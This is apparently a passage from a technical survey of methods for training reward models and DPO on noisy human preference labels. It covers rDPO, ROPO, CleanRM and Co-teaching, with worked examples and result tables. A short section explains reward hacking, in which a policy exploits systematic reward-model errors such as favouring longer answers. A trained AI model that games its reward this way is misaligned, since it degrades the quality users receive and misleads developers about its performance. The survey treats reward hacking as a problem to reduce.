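Researchers who test how noise affects preference learning usually simulate the annotator, because they need to know which labels are wrong. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) did this for two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Its simulated teachers compared clips using the task's true reward. One teacher made no mistakes, one flipped 10% of its answers at random, and one chose according to the Bradley–Terry rule, so its mistakes were mostly on near-ties. Other teachers skipped pairs of poor clips, called close pairs equal or gave more weight to the end of a clip.

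Lee and colleagues ran two training methods, including an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, ten times with each teacher. Both methods worked fairly well with correct labels but often did badly with either of the teachers that gave wrong labels. On the four-legged walking task, the teacher that called close pairs equal was more useful than the one that always picked the better clip, so forcing a choice between nearly equal clips may do some harm even when the choice is correct.

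Part of the damage may have come from how the software selected pairs for labelling. It picked pairs on which several reward models disagreed, and these are often near-ties, where the Bradley–Terry teacher errs most. Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which trains the network towards 95% confidence in each label instead of 100%, but it helped only slightly. *RIME* (2024), a later study of robots and noisy preferences, uses the same kind of teacher with an adjustable rate of random flips.

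Gao and colleagues tested the effect of 5% to 50% label noise on language models. They trained a reward model with 11 billion weights on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. They then used a language model with 770 million weights to generate eight responses to each prompt, and grouped these into four pairs. In each pair, they labelled the response with the higher reward score as preferred. After adding noise to the labels, they trained the smaller model on them with DPO and counted how often its new responses scored higher than those it gave before training.

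Below 30% noise, each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points, although training still helped slightly at 45%. In the sentiment experiment, performance also fell slowly at first and then steeply near 50% noise.

At the same noise rate, random flips and near-tie errors did similar harm. Gao and colleagues also tried keeping only the pairs with a wide gap between the large model's scores. This filter improved the results for near-tie errors, even when it removed more than half the data, but not for random flips, which are as common in pairs with wide gaps as in pairs with narrow ones. Developers don't have the true scores that the filter used, so the result shows what is possible under good conditions. The experiment also left out errors that follow a recognisable feature of the text, such as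 length, so its finding that the type of noise hardly matters doesn't extend to shared biases.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested how wrong labels affect reward models by replacing some of the human labels in HelpSteer2, which run from −3 to 3, with random draws from the seven levels. If the original label wasn't a tie, a random draw favors the same response 3 times in 7, reverses the preference 3 times in 7, and gives a tie 1 time in 7. Replacing half the labels therefore reverses about 21% and turns about 7% into ties, which is comparable to flipping 25%. They then evaluated the models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which measure how often a reward model scores the better response higher. Guessing gives about 0.5 on both.

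| Labels replaced | Comparable flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

With 25% of the data replaced, performance matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but fell by about 4 points on RewardBench, although Afsharrad and colleagues describe it as matching the baseline in general. Some of that drop may come from shorter training, since they describe training their main models for eight epochs and the noisy ones for five. Scores also vary between runs for reasons that have little to do with label noise.

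In their other noise test, moving labels up or down by one level had little effect. Such a move can turn a slight preference into a tie but can never reverse a preference, so this result provides little evidence about the effects of flipped labels.

The study also doesn't show whether its new loss resists noise better than the standard one, because Afsharrad and colleagues didn't train a standard Bradley–Terry model on the noisy labels. The new loss predicts the strength of a preference as well as its direction. The standard reward model did get worse with noise in *Two Minds Better Than One*, the two-network study of language models.

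### How training a policy enlarges the errors

A reward model's test accuracy can understate the harm from wrong labels, because reinforcement learning searches for responses that score highly. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose true quality and scoring error vary independently, with the same bell-shaped spread. If we pick the highest-scoring response out of many, error accounts on average for half of its lead over the mean score, even though the errors average zero across all the responses.

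This effect can be stronger when β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is smaller. The ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. If two responses are equally good and equally likely under the starting model, but the reward model overrates one by 0.5, the ideal policy produces the overrated response 2.7 times as often as the other when β is 0.5 and 148 times as often when β is 0.1.

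Smaller margins can make this worse. At 20% noise, the margins on close pairs shrink to about 60% of their proper size, and a developer might lower β to 60% of its old value to compensate. This restores the effect of those margins but also magnifies every other error in the scores by two thirds.

Systematic errors are the most dangerous, because a policy can exploit the same error in every response. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* that noisy labels and networks' tendency to learn shortcuts together lead reward models to overvalue superficial features such as length and phrasing. A policy can then write answers longer than any that annotators compared, and there are no labels at those lengths to correct the reward model. Developers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation.

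In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, labels with 50% noise contained no information about quality. DPO still changed the language model, and its responses after training lost to its earlier ones more often than they won.

Collecting new comparisons during training can limit the damage from wrong labels. In the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people kept labelling new clips, so they could mark down a trick that the reward model had overrated. A developer who trains a reward model once and then leaves it fixed can't correct it this way.

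## Can training tolerate wrong labels without finding them?

Training can limit the harm from wrong labels even if nobody knows which labels are wrong. Several methods keep all or most of the preference pairs and change the loss so that errors cancel out on average or have less influence. A two-network method has to outperform these methods to justify using a second network.

### Correcting for a known noise rate

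Forward correction, or F-correction, starts from the network's prediction of the true label and works out what the recorded label should then look like. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) proposed it for image classifiers. It multiplies the network's probabilities by a confusion table, which lists how often each true class receives each label, and computes the loss on the result. For preference pairs with a single noise rate ε, the predicted probability of the recorded label is

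(1 − ε) × σ(margin) + ε × σ(−margin)

In the earlier pair, A scores 2 and B scores 1. With ε at 0.2, the loss is 0.45 on a label that names A and 1.02 on a label that names B. The loss on a flipped label never exceeds −log 0.2, or 1.61, however far apart the scores are, so errors on easy pairs can't dominate training. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers is a forward correction with ε at 0.05.

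The developer has to estimate ε. One approach, described in the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), is to train an ordinary network on the noisy labels and estimate the table from its predicted probabilities. If everyone would choose the same response in a pair, the recorded labels favour it with probability 1 − ε. So if the network never gets above 80% confidence, even on its clearest pairs, the developer would estimate 20% noise. But if the noise really is 20% and 5% of careful people would disagree on even those pairs, the network's confidence levels off at 77%, and the developer overestimates the noise at 23%.

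Bad estimates of the table can make correction less effective. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* found that correction lost most of its gain when the table had to be estimated and noise was high. Preference data should be easier because it has only one rate to estimate.

Label smoothing, which Lee and colleagues tried in their robot experiments, is a simpler way to use ε, with 1 − ε as the target confidence in each label. Applied to direct preference optimisation, it gives conservative DPO (cDPO), whose loss is

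(1 − ε) × loss + ε × loss with the label flipped

When ε is 0.2, a label stops increasing the margin once the margin reaches 1.39. This discourages the network from fitting a flipped label with high confidence, but it also limits the margin on correct labels.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose a loss that subtracts the flipped term instead of adding it. Their method, robust DPO (rDPO), uses

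((1 − ε) × loss − ε × loss with the label flipped) / (1 − 2ε)

On the example pair, the ordinary losses are 0.31 for the correct label and 1.31 for the flipped one. With ε at 0.2, the corrected loss on the correct label is (0.8 × 0.31 − 0.2 × 1.31) / 0.6, or about −0.02. The corrected loss on the flipped label is about 1.65. If 80% of labels are correct, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, which is about 0.31, the same loss clean labels would give.

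The average stays at 0.31 for any noise rate below one half, but the individual losses move much further apart:

| Noise rate | Corrected loss, correct label | Corrected loss, flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.02 | 1.65 |
| 40% | −1.69 | 3.31 |
| 45% | −4.19 | 5.81 |

The gap is the score difference divided by 1 − 2ε. At 45% noise, the average over a mini-batch of 16 such pairs would typically differ from 0.31 by about 1.2, depending on how many of the labels were flipped. The formula is undefined at 50% noise because the divisor is zero.

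Chowdhury and colleagues point out that dropping the division keeps the variance bounded without changing which policy is best. But it shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't improve. In their theory, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, the same increase worked out earlier for random flips. The correction removes the bias in the margins but can't recover the information that the flips destroyed.

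The rDPO loss also equals the ordinary loss minus ε/(1 − 2ε) times the margin, so it has no lower limit. A network that can memorise individual labels can keep lowering it by widening the margin on every pair, including those with flipped labels. The proofs in *Provably Robust DPO* rule this out by limiting the size of the network's weights.

Image researchers had already run into this problem. Backward correction, also from *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, multiplies the losses by the inverse of the confusion table. With two classes and one noise rate, this gives exactly the rDPO formula. Forward correction often did better than backward correction on images, even though both are optimal with unlimited data. The paper suggests that the very unequal coefficients in the inverse table make learning harder.

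### What happens when the rate is wrong

On a pair where 90% of people would prefer A, flipping 20% of labels cuts the ideal margin from 2.20 to 1.05, as calculated earlier. Forward correction and rDPO both restore it to 2.20 if the developer sets the noise rate correctly. cDPO lowers it from 1.05 to 0.59, because it smooths labels that the flips have already made less decisive.

Underestimating the noise rate τ is safer than overestimating it. When the true rate is 20% and the developer sets τ to 10%, forward correction and rDPO give a margin of 1.39, which is still better than no correction. If τ is set to 30%, no finite margin fits the labels, and training keeps pushing the two scores apart. On a pair where 99% of people would prefer A, this happens once τ exceeds about 21%.

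Experimental results for these methods vary a lot. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They removed pairs with nearly equal rewards and flipped 40% of the remaining labels at random. After 1,000 steps, rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. DPO with noisy labels reached 0.88, and cDPO, which smooths the labels, did worse at 0.83. Smoothing helped when they trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, giving 0.87 compared with 0.78 for the ordinary loss and 0.94 for the rDPO correction.

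These were good conditions for rDPO because every pair was equally likely to have its label flipped and few pairs were near-ties. *ROPO* tested the same methods on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4 as the judge. With 40% of labels flipped, a Mistral model trained with rDPO won 83.2% of comparisons, barely more than the 82.7% for DPO, and cDPO won only 58.9%. The paper's explanation is that rDPO tolerates noise only when the noise rate it assumes equals the true rate, which developers rarely know.

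### Reducing the influence of suspect pairs

Robust preference optimisation (ROPO) doesn't need the exact noise rate. Ordinary DPO gives a pair more weight the more strongly the model's scores contradict the label, which helps if the label is correct and harms if it is flipped. ROPO gives the most weight to pairs with nearly equal scores and less to pairs whose scores strongly contradict the label. If the scores contradict the label by four points, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.98 out of 1, while ROPO, at its main setting, gives it 0.31.

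To tolerate wrong labels without finding them, ROPO adds a second term to the DPO loss, σ(−margin), which lies between 0 and 1. Its values for a label and for the flipped label add up to 1, so random flips below 50% rescale the average of this term but don't change which response it favours. On its own, though, the term pushes the model towards certainty even on a pair that people would split 60 to 40, so ROPO keeps some of the DPO loss to soften this effect.

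ROPO also does some selection. It drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, generates new responses to their prompts, and pairs these with the original responses, which it treats as better. On Reddit summaries, 60% of the pairs with the highest ROPO loss had flipped labels, compared with about 34% of those with the highest DPO loss. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, the changes to ROPO had these effects on Mistral's win rate:

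| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 82.7% |
| ROPO's added loss term | 86.3% |
| With filtering as well | 88.1% |
| With filtering and new responses | 87.7% |

*ROPO* calls filtering the most effective part, but in these results the loss term contributes about twice as much. The gains on Reddit summaries look much larger, partly because ROPO was trained for longer. With 20% of labels flipped, Mistral won 77.8% of comparisons after three epochs of ROPO and 56.8% after one epoch of DPO, a gap of 21 points. After one epoch of each, the gap was 12 points. DPO got worse with further training, so ROPO's ability to benefit from more epochs is an advantage, but some of it may come from the new responses.

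Geometric anchoring, from *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026), looks for fragile pairs instead of high losses. It temporarily applies the small change to the model's parameters that would most quickly lower the average margin in a mini-batch, measures how far each pair's margin falls, and gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall most. It doesn't use a noise rate.

The weights separate right labels from wrong ones only weakly. With 20% of labels flipped, 30.1% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs were wrong, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth. By the end of the first epoch, flipped pairs received 16.9% less weight on average, which reduced their share of the total weight from 20% to about 17%.

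Much of the benefit of geometric anchoring probably has little to do with noise. Without added label flips, Mistral's win rate on a chatbot test that adjusts for answer length was 3.6 points higher with geometric anchoring than with SimPO, a variant of DPO. With 20% of labels flipped, it was 2.7 points higher. Each training step takes about twice as long as with SimPO, but one epoch of geometric anchoring still beat two epochs of SimPO.

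Cho and colleagues also tested a systematic error by flipping labels to favour shorter responses. When they flipped at least 20% of labels this way, Dr.DPO, a method designed for noisy preferences, did worse than ordinary DPO. Geometric anchoring remained the most accurate method they tested. This test is more relevant to annotators' shared biases than random-flip experiments are.

A wrong label applies to a whole response, but parts of the response may still be good. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore weights individual tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. It ranks every token in a mini-batch by the probability the model gives it, then compares the preferred and rejected responses position by position. It gives a position less weight if the rejected token ranks higher.

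In theory, PORT's weights should depend on the chance of a flip and on how strongly a position would change the model. Developers can't observe the first, and the second takes a lot of computation, so PORT uses the difference in ranks instead. That difference had a correlation of only 0.45 with the quantity it replaces, so it explains about a fifth of the variation. The adjustment is also mild. At the paper's settings, weights can range only from about 1.1 to 2.0, so PORT never comes close to ignoring a token.

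Even so, PORT did well in the paper's tests. With 30% of labels flipped in AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and responses, a Llama 2 model won 67.6% of comparisons after training with PORT, 62.1% with rDPO, 60.5% with cDPO and 56.8% with DPO. On a smaller Qwen model, a filtering method called SamS matched PORT. Zhu and colleagues also tested PORT on HH-RLHF with 40% noise, where it raised the share of safe responses from 38% to 49% with simulated near-tie errors and from 38% to 53% with random flips.

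### Using a few trusted labels

If flip rates differ between examples, they generally can't be estimated from the noisy labels alone. A response with a 70% chance of being labelled "good" could be an excellent response rated carelessly or a borderline one rated carefully. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of trusted labels to tell these cases apart. It works with single responses labelled good or bad, such as thumbs-up ratings, and not with preference pairs.

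A small network first estimates how likely each response is to be labeled bad if it is good, and good if it is bad. CleanRM uses these two probabilities to undo the noise on average. If both are 20%, it changes a "good" label from 1 to 1.33 and a "bad" label from 0 to −0.33. A truly good response then has an 80% chance of getting 1.33 and a 20% chance of getting −0.33, so its expected value is 1.

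CleanRM then compares these recovered labels with the trusted ones using optimal transport, which measures the distance between two sets of points when they are matched as closely as possible. The distance is greater when the labels differ or the responses have different meanings. The network adjusts its estimated rates to reduce this distance. Finally, CleanRM trains the reward model with a corrected loss that uses each response's own rates. If the two rates are equal, this loss is the rDPO formula.

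Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean in three datasets and corrupted the rest at rates that depended on another reward model's predictions. They measured R², the share of the variation in the true labels that a reward model explains. A negative value means the model does worse than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
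| Ordinary loss | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| F-correction | −0.100 | 0.403 | 0.684 |
| CleanRM with one shared noise rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM with forward correction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| TrainRef, the best rival | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| Full CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Most of the gain over a single shared rate comes with the full method, which estimates rates for each response. Forward correction did worse than the rDPO-style correction here, the reverse of the usual result on images. CleanRM's lead of 0.013 to 0.052 over TrainRef is a fairer measure of the new design than its lead over the ordinary loss, because TrainRef also uses the clean labels. CleanRM didn't have the lowest average absolute error on any of the three datasets.

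Language models trained with its reward models were also safer. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a Qwen model's safety score was 0.665 with the ordinary reward model, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM.

The experiment probably overstates how well the method works. The flip rates came from a reward model, so a similar network could learn their pattern, and the trusted labels were correct by construction. Real experts disagree on close calls, and a developer who sends only unusual cases to experts would get a trusted set that doesn't resemble the rest of the data. Pan and colleagues leave the extension to preference pairs for future work.

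### What each method needs

| Method | Information from the developer | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| F-correction | The noise rate or confusion table | Noise doesn't depend on the content |
| cDPO | A smoothing level, usually the noise rate | Every label deserves the same doubt |
| rDPO | The noise rate | Every pair has the same chance of a flip |
| ROPO | The share of pairs to drop | Fewer than half the labels are wrong on every kind of pair |
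| Geometric anchoring | No noise rate | Wrong labels have more fragile margins |
| PORT | No noise rate | Token ranks reveal unreliable positions |
| CleanRM | Some clean labels | The clean labels represent the rest |

Knowing the exact noise rate isn't enough if the noise depends on the content. In the earlier example of annotators who always pick the longer answer, even if a developer gave rDPO the true rate of 20%, it would push the model towards length harder than DPO does, because every label favours the longer answer. Trusted labels could expose this bias if they include enough pairs where the shorter answer is better.

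### Labelling the same pairs again

A developer can also pay more people to label the same pairs. If each annotator errs independently on 20% of pairs, the majority of three is wrong on 10.4% and the majority of five on 5.8%. Majority voting requires no estimate of the noise rate, and it works whether or not errors depend on the content, as long as most people choose correctly on each pair.

However, labelling the same pairs repeatedly isn't the most efficient way to get more training data. With 20% noise, 100,000 pairs labelled once are worth about 36,000 clean pairs. With three labels per pair, the same 100,000 labels would cover only 33,333 pairs, and their majority labels would be worth about 21,000 clean pairs. If new pairs are cheap, a developer who only wants a more accurate reward model should generally label new ones.

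Repeated labels are more useful for measuring the noise. They show how often annotators agree, which limits the plausible range of ε, and which pairs they disagree on. A developer could label a small sample several times to set the noise rate for rDPO or to provide the trusted labels for a method like CleanRM.

Unanimous votes can still be wrong, though. As shown earlier, 73% agreement fits either a uniform error rate of 16% or a mixture of toss-ups and easy pairs. Fewer than 1% of unanimous votes by three people would be wrong in the first case, but about 11% in the second. Keeping only unanimous pairs would also leave out many of the hard cases that a trusted set needs to represent. Extra votes also can't correct a bias that most annotators share.

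## How do two networks choose which labels to trust?

A developer who can't pay for more labels can use the networks to look for wrong labels. ROPO did this with a single model by dropping the pairs with the highest loss. The methods here train two models and use each model's predictions or losses to decide which labels the other learns from.

### Co-training: two views of the same example

The idea of two learners supplying each other with training data goes back to *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998), which dealt with missing labels rather than wrong ones. The task was to identify course home pages, which made up 22% of 1,051 web pages from four university computer science departments. In each experiment, only 12 training pages had labels.

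Each page had two views: the words on the page and the words in the links pointing to it. Blum and Mitchell trained one classifier on each view. From a pool of unlabelled pages, each classifier then labelled the one it was most confident was a course page and the three it was most confident were not. They added those pages to the shared training set, retrained both classifiers, and repeated the process for 30 rounds. The combined error rate of the two classifiers fell from 11.1% to 5.0%. The page classifier improved most (12.9% to 6.2%), while the link classifier barely improved (12.4% to 11.6%), perhaps because links contain so few words.

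Blum and Mitchell also proved when this should work. Suppose that, among course pages, the words in the links are unrelated to the words on the page, and that the same holds among other pages. The words on the pages that the link classifier mislabels are then like those in a random sample of the pages' true class. Its mistakes therefore act as random label noise, which a learner can average out with enough data. The error rates can differ between the two classes, as long as they add up to less than 1. A link classifier that misses 60% of course pages and wrongly accepts 10% of the others would still provide good enough labels to train the page classifier. This conclusion is so strong that it made Blum and Mitchell doubt that real web pages fully satisfy the assumption.

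For each preference pair, both reward models receive the same prompt and the same two responses rather than separate views of the data. Any difference between their mistakes must therefore come from something other than the input, usually their random starting weights.

### Decoupling: learning only from disagreement

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2017), in *Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"*, applied two networks to the problem of wrong labels. They were concerned that wrong labels can cause most of the updates late in training. In a two-class problem with 20% of labels flipped, a classifier that updates only when its prediction contradicts the label gets 20% of its updates from flipped labels at the start, when it guesses at random. Once it is right 95% of the time, it contradicts a correct label on 4% of examples (0.05 × 0.8) and a flipped label on 19% (0.95 × 0.2), so 83%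 of its updates come from flipped labels.

Decoupling runs both networks on each mini-batch, discards the examples on which they predict the same class, and updates both networks on the rest using the recorded labels. Because labels play no part in this selection, the share of randomly flipped labels among the updates stays at 20% throughout training. As the networks improve, they disagree less often, so there are fewer updates.

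Preference data has two classes, so when the two networks disagree, one is right and the other is wrong. Training on a correct label then pushes the network that was wrong towards the right answer, while training on a flipped label pushes the network that was right away from it.

For the perceptron, a simple linear classifier, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that the expected number of updates is at most a constant times 1/(1 − 2ε)². Random flips increase the number of labels needed by the same factor. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the classifiers end up correct. If both networks make the same mistake, they agree, so Decoupling never corrects it. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz constructed a simple problem in which two randomly initialised classifiers start out with the same wrong answer on about a quarter of the inputs. The final error is then very likely to be at least 12.5%, even with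 perfect labels. They therefore recommend training both networks normally first and switching to Decoupling later.

"Decoupling 'when to update' from 'how to update'" tests its method on 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. The photographs came with names but no record of gender, so the labels came from an online service that guesses gender from a name and makes errors on unisex names. The noisier of the two training sets also labels everyone with an unrecognised name as male. Both networks trained normally for 5,000 steps and then with Decoupling for another 25,000. Accuracy, averaged over men and women, ended at 92.2% for one network and 91.9% for the other, compared with 88.9% for ordinary training. Ordinary training had also reached 92.2% at its best point, before it began to fit the wrong labels. Stopping it there would have worked as well, but finding that point requires clean test labels.

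### Small-loss selection by a single network

Decoupling keeps the noise rate constant, whereas small-loss selection is meant to reduce it. Small-loss selection treats the examples with the lowest training loss as correctly labelled and trains only on those. This relies on the network learning the common pattern before it memorises individual labelling errors.

*MentorNet* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) trains one network, StudentNet, on examples weighted by another, also called MentorNet. MentorNet learns its weighting from data, but without clean data to learn from, it has to follow a fixed rule. In the self-paced version, that rule is small-loss selection, so StudentNet in effect selects its own training examples.

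A network that selects its own examples can make its mistakes permanent. Suppose a pair's label is flipped, and a reward model wrongly scores the response marked as preferred 0.2 higher than the other. Its loss on the pair is 0.60, low enough for it to select the pair in some mini-batches. Training on the pair might raise the margin to 0.4 and lower the loss to 0.51, making the model more likely to select the pair again.

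### Co-teaching: each network selects for the other

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, kept small-loss selection but exchanged the selections. They gave two networks the same design and different random starting weights, and called the method Co-teaching. For each mini-batch, it works as follows:

1. Both networks compute their loss on every example.
2. Each network selects the share R(T) of examples on which its own loss is lowest.
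3. Each network updates its weights on the examples that its peer selected. This step is the cross-update.

The share that each network keeps falls during training according to

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/T_k, 1)

where T is the number of epochs completed, τ is the estimated noise rate and T_k is the number of epochs over which the share falls. Han and colleagues set T_k to 10 and τ to the true noise rate, which they knew because they had added the noise themselves. With mini-batches of 128 and τ at 0.45, each network keeps all 128 examples at the start, about 99 after five epochs, and about 70 from the tenth epoch onwards.

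The share of examples kept starts high because an untrained network's losses are a poor guide to which labels are wrong, and because wrong labels do little harm before memorisation begins. It then falls so that the networks are leaving out suspect examples by the time they could memorise them. *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (Chadwick and Newman, 2019) notes that if T_k is too long, the networks learn the wrong labels before they can exclude them, and if it is too short, they start excluding examples before they have learned the pattern. But in Han and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, changing T_k from 5 to 10 or 15 epochs changed accuracy by about half a point at most. Reward models usually train for one epoch, so a developer would have to count T and T_k in mini-batches instead.

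In *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021) replaced the T_k schedule with two stages of training. They trained both networks normally until performance stopped improving, then fine-tuned them with Co-teaching. They found this more stable than adjusting T_k. Normal training gives the networks time to memorise label errors, so the researchers also limited how many internal features each network could use.

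Another drawback of co-teaching is that training two networks at once takes twice as much memory. Chadwick and Newman point this out, and they used a fairly small network for that reason.

### A mini-batch of six preference pairs

In this example, two reward models, A and B, receive the same mini-batch of six preference pairs, and the labels on pairs 5 and 6 are flipped. The developer has set τ to one third, and the schedule has finished, so each model selects four pairs.

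| Pair | Label | A's loss | B's loss | A selects it | B selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0.05 | 0.13 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Correct | 0.20 | 0.31 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Correct | 0.31 | 0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Correct | 0.97 | 0.47 | No | Yes |
| 5 | Flipped | 2.58 | 3.05 | No | No |
| 6 | Flipped | 0.60 | 1.31 | Yes | No |

Both models leave out pair 5 because they strongly favour the response that its label rejects. Model A ranks pairs 4 and 6 the wrong way round, so it drops a correct label and keeps a flipped one. Label precision, the share of selected labels that are correct, is 75% for Model A and 100% for Model B, compared with 67% for the whole mini-batch.

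After the exchange, A trains on pairs 1, 2, 3 and 4, which all have correct labels. B trains on pairs 1, 2, 3 and 6, so the flipped label on pair 6 gets through. The other methods would use the same mini-batch differently:

| Method | Pairs that update A | Pairs that update B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | All six | All six |
| Decoupling | 4 and 6 | 4 and 6 |
| Self-paced MentorNet | 1, 2, 3 and 6 | (no second model) |
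| Co-teaching | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1, 2, 3 and 6 |

Decoupling would use only the two pairs on which the models predict different winners. One of those two has a flipped label, so half the labels it uses would be wrong, compared with one third on average.

The exchange doesn't reduce the immediate harm from pair 6. As in DPO, a pair has more weight the more strongly the model's scores contradict its label. Pair 6 has a weight of 0.45 for A and 0.73 for B, so the flipped label moves B further than it would have moved A.

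The cross-update delays the point at which a model trains on its own mistakes, and it helps only if the models correct themselves in the meantime. A doesn't train on pair 6, which it selected by mistake, and the correct label on pair 4 may help it rank similar pairs properly. If so, its loss on pair 6 will rise and it will stop selecting the pair. If A doesn't improve, it will send pair 6 to B in every epoch. B's loss on the pair will gradually fall until B selects it too, and from then on both models will train on it.

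The networks select some wrong labels even if their losses rank every pair perfectly. Chadwick and Newman note that the number of wrong labels varies between mini-batches, while each network drops a fixed share. If a third of all labels are flipped at random, about 32% of mini-batches of six contain at least three flipped labels, but each network drops only two pairs per mini-batch. On average, 11% of the selected labels would be wrong. With mini-batches of 128, the figure would be about 2.5%, so a method of this kind should work better with large mini-batches.

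### Do the two networks make different mistakes?

Han and colleagues compare the exchange to students checking each other's exam papers, since people find it hard to spot their own errors. They argue that two networks with different starting weights learn different decision boundaries, so each can filter out errors that the other would keep.

Exchanging selections helps less when the two networks make the same mistakes. Suppose each network wrongly selects 20% of the flipped labels. Both will select the same 4% of flipped labels if their mistakes are unrelated, but the same 20% if their mistakes are identical. In the latter case, each network receives the same flipped labels it would have chosen for itself.

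Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained many copies of a network from different random starting weights, including 27 on ImageNet, 20 on CIFAR-100 and 100 on a set of programming questions. For each example, they measured the share of copies that classified it correctly. From early in training, nearly all the copies were right about some examples and nearly all were wrong about the rest. If the copies had learned independently, the share for most examples would have been close to the average accuracy. The copies also tended to give the same wrong answers.

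Some of this similarity is unavoidable. *When Deep Classifiers Agree* (2021) explains that two networks must agree on some correct answers once their error rates add up to less than 100%. For example, two networks that are each right on 90% of examples are both right on at least 80%. To account for this, Hacohen and colleagues compared their networks with simulated classifiers that had the same accuracy but made independent errors. The real networks were far more alike. The order of learning also stayed much the same when the networks had different designs or trained on different samples of the data.

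However, when Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels at random, the networks memorised them in different orders. Han and colleagues' premise is therefore half right. Two networks tend to find the same examples hard, so both are likely to drop the same difficult but correct labels. But they probably memorise different randomly flipped labels first, so each may leave out a flipped label that the other has begun to fit. The evidence for this difference is indirect, because Hacohen and colleagues shuffled all the labels instead of mixing wrong ones with right ones.

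If both networks share a bias, exchanging selections can strengthen it. *Improving Medical Annotation Quality to Decrease Labeling Burden Using Stratified Noisy Cross-Validation* (2020) gives the example of a dataset where one class is much more common than the other. Both networks learn the common class first, give its examples low losses and keep selecting them for each other. Selecting separately from each class is difficult because a mini-batch may contain only one or two examples of the rarer class. In preference data, randomly ordering the responses keeps the two classes equal, but the networks could still select too few of the uncommon kinds of pairs, such as those where the shorter answer is better.

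Label sources of uneven quality cause a related problem. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a dataset in which most of the wrong labels were in one class. Co-teaching ranks the whole mini-batch together, so it can discard informative examples from the clean class. A developer who mixed expert and crowdworker labels would risk losing the experts' hardest pairs in the same way.

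### The bias–variance analysis

Han and colleagues offered no theory of why Co-teaching works. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2022) tried to supply one in *Compressing Features for Learning with Noisy Labels*. They studied dropout, a technique that randomly switches off some of a network's internal features during training. Each random choice of features gives a slightly different network, so a network trained this way behaves like a group of networks.

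The average loss on noisy labels splits into a constant, a bias term and a variance term. The bias is the distance between the group's average prediction and the distribution of the noisy labels, and the variance measures how far the individual predictions are from that average. Low bias is desirable with clean labels, but with noisy labels it means that the network has fitted the noise. An ordinary network without dropout has no variance term, so training only reduces the bias. Dropout adds variance, which makes the bias a smaller part of what training minimises.

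To include Co-teaching, Chen and colleagues multiply the loss on each label by the probability that the peer network gives that label, so labels with a low probability count for less. By their theorem, the bias doesn't rise if the peer's probability is high enough, and the variance doesn't fall under a stricter condition. They conclude that the exchange makes networks less likely to fit wrong labels.

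The theorem doesn't hold for ordinary class labels, though. It assigns an upper bound of 1 to a normalising constant, which is the sum of the network's class probabilities, each raised to a power between 0 and 1. Raising a probability to such a power can't make it smaller, so the sum is at least 1. For example, suppose there are two classes, the noisy labels split 80 to 20, the network already predicts 80 to 20, and the peer gives each class 50%. The theorem's condition for the bias holds, but the reweighted prediction becomes 67 to 33, so the bias rises from zero.

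The analysis also wouldn't explain the exchange between the networks, even if the theorem were sound. It doesn't require the peer to make different mistakes, so the same argument would apply to a network that weighted its own examples.

Chen and colleagues ran more informative experiments on ANIMAL-10N, a set of photographs of ten easily confused animals in which an estimated 8% of the labels are wrong. A single network with a form of dropout scored 81.0%. Fine-tuning two such networks with Co-teaching and averaging their predictions raised this to 84.1% when each network discarded 10% or 20% of the examples. When they discarded 50%, far more than the noise rate, the pair still scored 83.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute that gain to the averaging rather than the cross-update. If so, averaging could account for about 2.3 of the 3.1 points that Co-teaching appeared to add. A fair test of Co-teaching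 should therefore compare it with two ordinary networks whose predictions are averaged.

### The 2018 results

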